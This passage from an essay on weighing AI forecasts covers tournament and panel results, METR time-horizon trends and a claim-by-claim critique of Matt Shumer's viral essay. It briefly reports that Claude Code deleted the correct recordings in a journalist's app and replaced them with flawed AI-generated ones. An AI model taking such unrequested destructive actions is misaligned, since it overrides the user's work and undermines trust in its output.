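| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Neither group gave any of the four outcomes even a 50% chance. The experts were less surprised every time, though, and the last column measures by how much. Each of its figures is a likelihood ratio, which tells someone how far to shift their trust after seeing the result. A person who had considered the two groups equally credible about AI would, after the Olympiad result alone, favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply:

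(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

The four questions were not independent, so the odds of 65 to 1, which would almost settle whom to believe about AI, are probably too high. All four depended largely on how fast language models improved after 2022, so a person who was wrong about that would probably be wrong on all of them. In the extreme case, a forecaster might think that any AI able to win Olympiad gold would certainly have reached the other three scores. Her probability for all four results together would then be the same as her probability for Olympiad gold. If both groups thought this way, the combined ratio would be only 3.7. The real figure probably lies between 3.7 and 65, and nothing published narrows that range much.

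The ratio also compares group averages, and some superforecasters will have expected much faster progress than others. Predicting test scores more accurately does not make the experts better guides to how AI will affect accountancy. Economists and machine-learning experts badly overestimated how much AI would speed up the developers in METR's first trial.

The experts' advantage on AI may have come partly from expecting a lot of progress from any technology in their own field. Experts on green technology also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

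The institute had also hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

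### Test scores, revenue and public concern

In 2019 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts about AI from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters underestimated progress in AI's scores on benchmark tests but overestimated progress in computing power and the number of relevant publications.

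Their forecasts were also less informative than usual for Metaculus. On the site's logarithmic scale, a maximally uncertain forecast scores zero. Forecasts on these questions averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities. About 30% of the forecasts scored no better than a maximally uncertain one.

A group that expected very fast progress did better in 2025. The AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the engineer's view of accountancy would have seemed normal to this group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, which OpenAI announced around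 the time the survey opened.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
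| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the test scores but far too low on revenue and too high on public concern. Epoch AI suspects that they had worse data to extrapolate from on these real-world effects. The revenue forecasts also show the limits of extrapolation. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. The $4.7 billion baseline was out of date, and the true figure for the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. But even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold.

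Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder forecasts of test scores than those who expected it later, but the two camps were about equally accurate. We therefore can't tell from a good one-year record which camp is right about 2030, just as we could learn little about catastrophes by 2100 from accuracy in the 2022 tournament. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether high scores will lead to machines that do everyone's job.

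### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the institute began asking a larger group about AI at regular intervals. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the first results from 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people working in the AI industry and AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer many of the same questions. The panel is due to run for three years.

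These experts disagreed a lot, but their professions didn't explain why. The researchers compared each kind of expert with every other kind on questions about AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance would produce about 5%. So economists were not noticeably more sceptical than computer scientists. The panel is less informative about people who build the leading models, because it had only 20 industry members from five of the biggest AI companies.

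Superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable forecasts on 69% of the questions about AI progress. When they did differ, the superforecasters usually expected less.

Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or later, but some forecasts can already be checked. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how well the best AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert substantially underestimated progress.

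A commenter on that post objected that the hard set contained only 15 problems. When the experts made their forecasts, the top four models had each solved just one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the number solved by at least one model rose by only two.

The objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so 14% means about two correct answers and 33% means five. A model that solves 5 out of 15 could have a true success rate on such problems of anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so GPT-5.2's score is weak evidence of how well it can program. But the experts were forecasting the best score that any model would get over a whole year. They should have allowed for the fact that testing many models on a few problems makes a lucky high score more likely.

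The mathematics forecasts also look too slow. In the panel's early waves, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have solved more or less all of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier more than four years before that date.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute initially misinterpreted one of the panel's most quoted results. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario.

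The experts had answered a different question, as the blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. An expert who felt certain that 23% of colleagues would choose it should answer 23%, and so should an expert who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that no one would. The first expert may think rapid progress very unlikely, while the second gives it almost a one-in-four chance.

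Asking for the probability that the panel would collectively choose "rapid" would not have produced the experts' own beliefs either. In titotal's example, an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also believes that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened, and wrongly report it 20% of the time if it didn't. She should then give this probability that the panel will say "rapid":

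0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

Respondents may have misread the question because it was three and a half pages long. One superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". Its researchers asked about the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but votes can be counted and the forecasts scored. They added that the error affected one question and none of the main findings. titotal agreed that the error didn't discredit the other 17 questions, but regretted it because few of those questions were about AI progress as a whole. He suggested asking people directly for their own probability of rapid progress, and then adding a question that can be scored.

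Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, also thought that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, since it has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panelists who expected much less had no slower scenario to choose. The list may also have made fast progress seem normal, much as question wording changed the answers in AI Impacts' surveys. The institute replied that it had asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower.

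In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel more carefully about AGI, which it defined as a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened.

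The experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. They gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 if it did (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). On the same condition, they gave a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

### Forecasts beside a trend line

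The same wave allows a direct comparison between people's forecasts and trend extrapolation. The institute asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Panelists forecast what the record would be at the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours.

A steady trend makes its own forecast. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it will be:

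*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The last two rows of the table show this formula's results starting from 20 April, using the two doubling times that researchers have estimated from METR's data. Those estimates are for the 50% horizon, so using them here assumes that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate.

| Forecast | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | Reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (median) | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
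| Superforecasters (median) | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public (median) | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.5 hours | 2027 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 11 hours | 2026 |

Experts' and superforecasters' predictions for the end of 2026 almost exactly matched the older, slower trend. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the forecasts of experts and superforecasters.

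The forecasts for eight hours imply much slower progress than either trend. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings. If the experts are right about both 2026 and 2030, each doubling after 2026 will take more than two years, instead of seven months or less.

Experts could have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, for example a shortage of computing power or training data. METR may also be running out of tasks long enough to test new models. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few tasks that long. The year somebody reports an eight-hour result may therefore depend on when METR can measure one. But an expert who accepts the trend for 2026 and still forecasts 2030 should be able to say what will slow the trend down.

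Trend extrapolation is a useful starting point for judging such a claim, because the speaker then has to explain any departure from the trend. But it can't show how long the trend will last, and people have to choose which trend to extend. Here, the choice between seven months and 89 days changes the forecast for December by a factor of three.

### Who has been closest recently

By spring 2026, the superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts on these questions. Their forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than the experts', and their median year for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at 7 and electricity at 8. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters'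 average rose most, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

The 2022 results are a good reason to discount superforecasters' AI forecasts from that time, but a weaker reason to discount their new ones, because part of a superforecaster's skill is revising a forecast when the evidence changes.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. He thinks leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, but only a little. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18.

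That is a generous allowance, since it gives a prediction three times as long as promised to come true. Some leaders also missed by more. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. When 2025 ended, the best models still failed at some basic tasks. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so his conclusion favors his own view, although he says his own numerical forecasts were also too slow.

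His rule would stretch the engineer's prediction of three years to between three and nine. But the rule comes from predictions about the near future of AI systems, and the engineer is also predicting what accountancy firms will do.

The panel's later waves will take longer to score. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone arguing from memory would probably have claimed that it proved the forecast correct.

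The next wave covered AI's benefits. One question was about American life expectancy in 2100, so few of the panelists will live to see whether their forecasts were right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

### AI systems as forecasters

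The institute's ForecastBench compares people and AI systems on a changing set of questions about the future. Someone who always says 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Harford reports that superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI forecasters 68.8, the public 62.8 and ordinary LLMs a little over 61.

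Metaculus found something similar when it compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs in summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within the range of chance. A year earlier they had led by 20 points per question. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

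The contest also shows that a crowd can forecast well only if its members have some skill. A team of all 274 programs did far worse than the best ten and trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that this was probably true then but that he now thinks the two are close. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the answer. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, has the opposite interest. After the institute asked superforecasters in early 2026 about AI beating them on ForecastBench, Good Judgment disputed the published summary in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, objecting that "bullish" was the wrong word for their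 answers.

Good Judgment's objection to the benchmark itself is easier to check. Only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and most of those cover short periods or come from regularly updated datasets. An AI forecaster with a good score may therefore be worth consulting about whether a benchmark record will be broken by Christmas, but it has no more of a track record than the engineer on whether accountancy firms will still employ accountants in three years.

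## Two arguments worked through from claim to verdict

People can judge an argument about AI in six steps: state the claim, name the kind of knowledge behind it, check the speaker's evidence, add evidence from elsewhere, give a probability, and say what would change it. The two arguments here support opposite conclusions. One is a real essay by an insider who thinks AI is about to transform all office work, and the other is an invented report by a professional who saw AI fail five times out of five.

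### What Shumer claimed

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that makes AI writing tools. In February 2026 he published *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) on the social network X. It drew more than 80 million views there, according to The Free Press' *Are We at an AI Precipice?*. Fortune printed a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026).

He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people saw how much Covid was about to change their lives. He wrote that he now describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to finished work better than his own. He said the AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes what is wrong. He expected lawyers, accountants, doctors and other professionals to have the same experience soon.

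Shumer said that people in the industry were "not making predictions", only reporting what had already happened in their own jobs. That is true of some of his claims, but the ones that alarmed people are forecasts.

| Shumer's claim | Type of claim | Knowledge behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can build and test a whole app from a description | Can do it now | His own use |
| The app is "usually perfect" | Does it reliably | His own use, without a count |
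| For the managing partner of a large law firm, AI is like having a team of associates | Is useful for it | One lawyer's experience, at second hand |
| If AI "kind of works" on a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months | Will do it by a date | His impression of the trend |
| AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years | Will do it by a date | A forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic |

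### Building an app from a description

One good success is enough to show that AI can do this at all, and Shumer is not the only person to report one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, called the essay a "masterpiece of hype", but he agrees in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that something had recently changed. He quotes a friend, a skilled programmer, who could now give a system a description, leave it to work, and sometimes get the right answer. Redwood Research, an organisation that works on AI safety, made a narrower claim in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). It limits the claim to work that people can check easily and cheaply, and treats tasks that need few new ideas as a separate group.

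There is at least a 95% chance that the best systems of February 2026 could sometimes build a working app this way. Only evidence that the successes depended on hidden human help would lower that estimate much.

"Usually perfect" is much harder to support. Shumer doesn't say how many apps he requested, how complicated they were or how many went wrong. Marcus compares Shumer's account with that of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who found Claude Code perfect at some times and maddening at others. It once deleted the correct recordings of English sounds in her app and replaced them with AI-generated ones that were all slightly wrong.

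Shumer checked the apps by using them, which shows whether the buttons work but not whether a stranger could get at users' data. Marcus doubts that AI-written code is secure. His programmer friend feared that systems become more dangerous as they come closer to looking right, because people stop checking them.

Marcus overreaches in the other direction when he objects that no AI can reliably do, without error, every five-hour task that people can do. Shumer claimed much less than that, and no human programmer could meet that standard either. A fairer version of the reliability claim is that most of the complex apps ordinary developers requested that month needed no corrections. A probability of about 10% seems right for that claim. It should rise if someone listed apps in advance, had the AI build them all, and outside programmers inspected the code and found that most needed no corrections.

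Shumer also argued that AI had begun to build its own successors. He quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. OpenAI was in a position to know this, but helping a team with such tasks is well short of replacing it. *Something Big Is Happening* also cites Amodei's view that AI might be only one or two years from building the next generation autonomously. Nobody can score that forecast until 2027 or 2028.

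### From "kind of works" to "near perfectly" in six months

Shumer's full essay used METR's time horizons to describe AI progress. According to a Japanese summary, @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告* (2026), he wrote that AI could do ten-minute tasks a year earlier and five-hour tasks by the time of Claude Opus 4.5, and that the figure doubled about every seven months. These numbers are inconsistent. Going from ten minutes to five hours in a year is a thirtyfold increase, or almost five doublings, which is one every two and a half months. The starting figure seems wrong, because METR's table of January 2026 gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

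*Something Big Is Being Sold*, a claim-by-claim reply, accepts that METR's data are real but points out two omissions. The horizons are for a 50% success rate, and they cover only coding and research tasks.

The success rate matters a great deal to Shumer's six-month rule. Suppose that "kind of works" means success half the time. In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. The first figure is about 5.2 times the second. If that gap stays the same, the horizon has to grow 5.2 times before a task that AI now completes half the time becomes one that it completes 80% of the time:

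log₂(16 / 3.1) ≈ 2.4 doublings

That takes about seven months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, and about 17 months if it doubles every seven months. An 80% success rate is also far from "near perfectly". The S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results implies that reaching 99% would take almost eight doublings, or nearly two years on the faster trend.

AI has improved faster than these averages in some fields, as it did in mathematics on FrontierMath's hardest tier between May and September 2026. So the rule can hold for particular tasks, but Shumer had no grounds for calling it almost certain. If AI gets a type of task right half the time today, a 20% chance that it will get it right at least 95% of the time in six months is a more reasonable estimate. Testers could improve that estimate by listing such tasks now and running them again in the spring.

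### Half of entry-level office jobs

Shumer wrote that Amodei had predicted AI *will* eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. But according to the economist Luis Garicano in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, Amodei told Axios in 2025 that AI *could* do this within five years and push American unemployment as high as 20%. Shumer's version is a stronger claim, because something that "could" happen may still be unlikely.

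Garicano sees no sign of a jobs collapse. He cites an American unemployment rate of 4.1%, half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out. That is good evidence against mass unemployment now, but weaker evidence about junior office staff. If their jobs made up a tenth of employment, losing one in twenty of those jobs would add at most half a point to the national rate. The forecast also runs to 2030, so it could still come true.

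A better objection is that AI's ability to do the work doesn't remove the job. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón argues that the comparison with Covid fails because a virus spreads regardless of human institutions, while markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules slow the adoption of AI. Shumer partly agrees. He tells readers that licensed professions and heavily regulated industries will have more time, so he and Pavón differ mainly over how much more.

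*Something Big Is Happening, And Something Big Is Missing* (2026) accepts Shumer's account of AI's capabilities but argues that he left out growth in demand. If AI halves the hours an accountant spends on a tax return, and the lower price leads clients to buy twice as much tax advice, accountants will work as many hours as before. Growth in demand protects jobs only while the work still needs a person. Shumer thinks it won't, because he considers AI a general substitute for mental work. His own example of building an app with AI doesn't show that, since he still chooses which app to build and decides whether it is good enough.

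In another reply, *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed. They object to the essay's alarm and want laws that make AI easier to use. They disagree with Shumer about how people should respond, so their reply gives no reason to think AI is less capable.

Shumer later made a weaker claim. Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI* quotes him as saying that people have a right to advance warning even if there is only "a small chance" that things go as he expects. This is a reasonable defence of publishing a warning, since even a 5% risk of losing one's income may well justify building up savings, as he recommends. But a small chance doesn't justify telling readers, as his essay did, that he *knew* the next few years would be disorienting.

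Splitting the jobs claim into two parts gives a rough probability. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI could do most entry-level office work by early 2031 and, if it could, a 12.5% chance that firms would already have cut half the jobs. The claim then has a 5% chance of being true (0.4 × 0.125). Both inputs are guesses, but anyone who argues for a much higher probability has to say which one is too low. A sharp fall in junior hiring at firms that use AI heavily, compared with similar firms that don't, would be a good reason to raise the second input.

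### What a commercial interest changes

Several readers thought that Shumer was selling something. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* quotes Paulo Carvão, who wrote in Forbes that the essay reads at times like a sales pitch. In *The "world" according to AI pushers*, Nahman thought that Shumer had borrowed the tone of a whistle-blower. Shumer sells AI products, invests in AI companies, and urged readers to pay $20 a month for ChatGPT or Claude and follow him on X to learn which chatbot is best. His company owns neither product, but his business gains from enthusiasm about AI in general.

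A speaker's word is weaker evidence when they have an interest in being believed. Suppose an independent reviewer recommends 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones. Her recommendation multiplies the odds that a product is good by 4. A salesman who recommends every good product and 95% of the bad ones multiplies those odds by only 1.05, so a customer learns almost nothing from his praise. But his praise doesn't lower the odds, so a customer who concludes that the product must be bad because he profits from selling it has discounted too far. She should go back to what she would have believed if he had said nothing.

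The discount applies only to claims that rest on the speaker's word. METR's measurements are as accurate in Shumer's essay as anywhere else. His description of his working week depends on his word, so his record matters there. According to Wikipedia, The Guardian recalled that he had once wrongly announced a model as the world's "top open-source model".

People with a stake in a claim can also mislead by leaving things out, so it helps to look for what someone without a stake would have included. The 50% success rate is one example. Marcus points out another, METR's trial of developers who wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

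Statements that go against a speaker's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason. Marcus is known for doubting LLMs, and one post criticizing him for it is titled *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. He had little to gain by agreeing that coding systems had changed, so his agreement is more informative than an investor's would be.

The same standard has to apply to sceptics. Shumer wrote that anyone who still thought AI had stalled was out of date or had an incentive to play it down, which allowed him to dismiss critics without answering them. Some of his critics dismiss AI's defenders in the same way. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu scores the forecasts of Zitron, a critic of AI who had also attacked Shumer's essay. Luu anticipates accusations of bias by disclosing his index funds, his start-up investments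 and a failed job interview at an AI laboratory. He then gives figures that anyone can look up. For example, Zitron described Meta in November 2024 as "kind of a dying company", and its revenue grew by 22% the next year. This is a reason to distrust Zitron's business forecasts, but it has little bearing on his complaint that Shumer made AI's testing of software sound flawless, which readers can check against the essay.

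### Five failures in five attempts

The other argument is invented. Suppose the accountant returns to her chatbot with five client cases and gets five wrong answers. She concludes that even the best AI systems fail at most tax work. Her training lets her recognise a wrong answer, so we can accept that all five were wrong. But it is uncertain whether her trial was a fair test of the best systems.

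Consider two hypotheses, that the best systems succeed on 80% of such cases and that they succeed on 20%. If her trial was representative and the cases were independent, the chance of five failures is:

If they succeed 80% of the time: 0.2⁵ = 0.00032

If they succeed 20% of the time: 0.8⁵ = 0.32768

Ratio: 0.32768 / 0.00032 = 1,024

The failures are 1,024 times as likely if the lower figure is right as they are if the higher one is. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would now be 99.9% sure of the lower one.

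But suppose she used the free version, typed in short summaries instead of the clients' documents, and chose cases that had already puzzled her colleagues. A listener might see a 60% chance that this set-up was unrepresentative, and assume that in such a set-up any system would fail nine times in ten. The chance of five failures in the bad set-up is then the same under both hypotheses:

0.9⁵ = 0.59049

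The listener now weights the two possibilities, 40% for a representative set-up and 60% for an unrepresentative one:

If they succeed 80% of the time: 0.4 × 0.00032 + 0.6 × 0.59049 = 0.000128 + 0.354294 = 0.354422

If they succeed 20% of the time: 0.4 × 0.32768 + 0.6 × 0.59049 = 0.131072 + 0.354294 = 0.485366

Ratio: 0.485366 / 0.354422 ≈ 1.37

The same five failures now favour the lower figure by only about 1.4 to 1, which would move someone from 50% to 58%. Even slight doubt about the set-up removes most of their force:

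| Chance that the set-up was unrepresentative | How far five failures favour 20% over 80% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 1% | 53 to 1 |
| 10% | 6 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.4 to 1 |

A system that usually succeeds would hardly ever fail five times in a fair test. If the system is that good, a bad set-up is by far the more likely explanation for the failures, even if one seemed unlikely beforehand.

More failures in the same set-up wouldn't help the accountant's case. After ten in a row the ratio falls to about 1.2 to 1, because such a long run mostly suggests that something is wrong with the trial. Changing the set-up each time would help more. If every attempt had its own separate 60% chance of being unrepresentative, the chance of each failure would be 0.62 under the 80% hypothesis and 0.86 under the 20% one. Five failures would then favour the lower figure by about 5 to 1:

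(0.86 / 0.62)⁵ ≈ 5.1

It would be better still to remove the doubt. She could run the cases on the strongest available model, with the full documents and access to the tax code. If four of the five came out right, and this set-up was representative, the result would favour 80% by 64 to 1:

(5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 0.4096 / 0.0064 = 64

Until she does that, the listener should stay close to whatever they believed before hearing about her five cases.

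### Turning the failures into a forecast

The accountant and the engineer disagree about what will happen within three years, so they need a question that somebody can settle. They could ask whether, by October 2029, any AI system on sale will correctly complete at least 80% of tax cases that take a qualified accountant eight hours. A second accountant would judge the work without knowing who did it.

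METR's time horizon is a well-measured trend on roughly similar tasks, though most of them involve software. The starting point is the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours from 8 May 2026. Tax work may be harder for AI than software tasks of the same length, so let *k* be the number of times longer the software horizon must be. If *k* is 4, for example, a system needs a 32-hour horizon on METR's tasks before it can manage eight-hour tax cases. The number of doublings still to come is:

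log₂(8*k* / 3.1)

| Adjustment for tax work | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Date if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 1) | 1.4 | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| *k* = 4 | 3.4 | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| *k* = 16 | 5.4 | August 2027 | June 2029 |

The values of *k* are guesses, but there are reasons to think it is well above 1. METR's tasks come with the information needed to do them, whereas a client may not mention the flat he rents out abroad. Software also suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while an expert has to check a tax memo. But tax law is written down and a model can search it, which could make *k* lower. The accountant could narrow the range by giving current systems cases of different lengths and noting the length at which they begin to fail.

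Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) warned that METR's tasks may not measure horizons beyond about eight hours well, so proof may come later than these dates.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring forecasts, the median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. Those dates are for METR's tasks, so they are comparable with the first row of the table. If tax work needs two more doublings, at seven months each, the dates move to about 2029 and 2031. The experts' date would be later still if progress slowed as much as their forecasts imply.

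### Averaging sources that may share an error

To combine these sources, the listener must first turn each into an answer to the same question. For October 2029, the adjusted trend might justify 80%, the superforecasters' median about 50% and the experts' about 30%. These figures average 53%, but they are rough because a median gives only one point on a curve.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that the sources share. If *n* sources are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, their average is only as good as this number of independent sources:

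*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more sources can never raise that total above 2.

The three estimates for tax work could all be wrong in the same way, because they all start from METR's measure and use the same guesses about *k*. If tax work were 100 times as hard as the tests, even the seven-month trend would not reach it until January 2031, and averaging the estimates would not reveal the mistake. Having three sources should therefore not make a listener more confident. About 50% is a fair answer until someone tests AI on real tax cases.

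Repetition is an extreme case of shared error, because if the original claim is wrong, so is the repeated one. Shumer repeats Amodei's jobs forecast, so the two count as one forecast. *Something Big Is Being Sold* quotes Marcus for its two points about METR, so it and Marcus count as one source on those points. That hardly matters here, since anyone can confirm both points from METR's own description of its tests.

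Sometimes we know which way forecasters are likely to err together. Both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how well AI would do on tests, which is a reason to lean towards the trend when a task resembles a test. That reason doesn't extend to how quickly firms will change, since Hinton's advice about radiologists erred in the opposite direction.

A listener also shouldn't average the result of a good direct test with the opinions of people who haven't seen it. If the accountant ran a fair trial on 50 cases, her result should largely replace a guess based on software tasks. A listener shouldn't average answers to different questions either. The experts' median year for AGI, 2050, concerns nearly all non-physical work, so it can't simply be averaged with estimates for tax cases.

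The engineer claimed that AI would be *doing* the accountant's job, which also requires firms to hand over the work. Suppose that, if a capable system exists by October 2029, there is a 20% chance that most firms will already let it handle cases without an accountant redoing the work. His forecast then has a probability of about 10% (0.5 × 0.2). If an insurer agreed to cover tax returns that no person had checked, that would be a reason to raise the 20%. If the best systems were still failing most eight-hour cases in a fair trial at the end of 2028, the 50% chance of a capable system should fall sharply.
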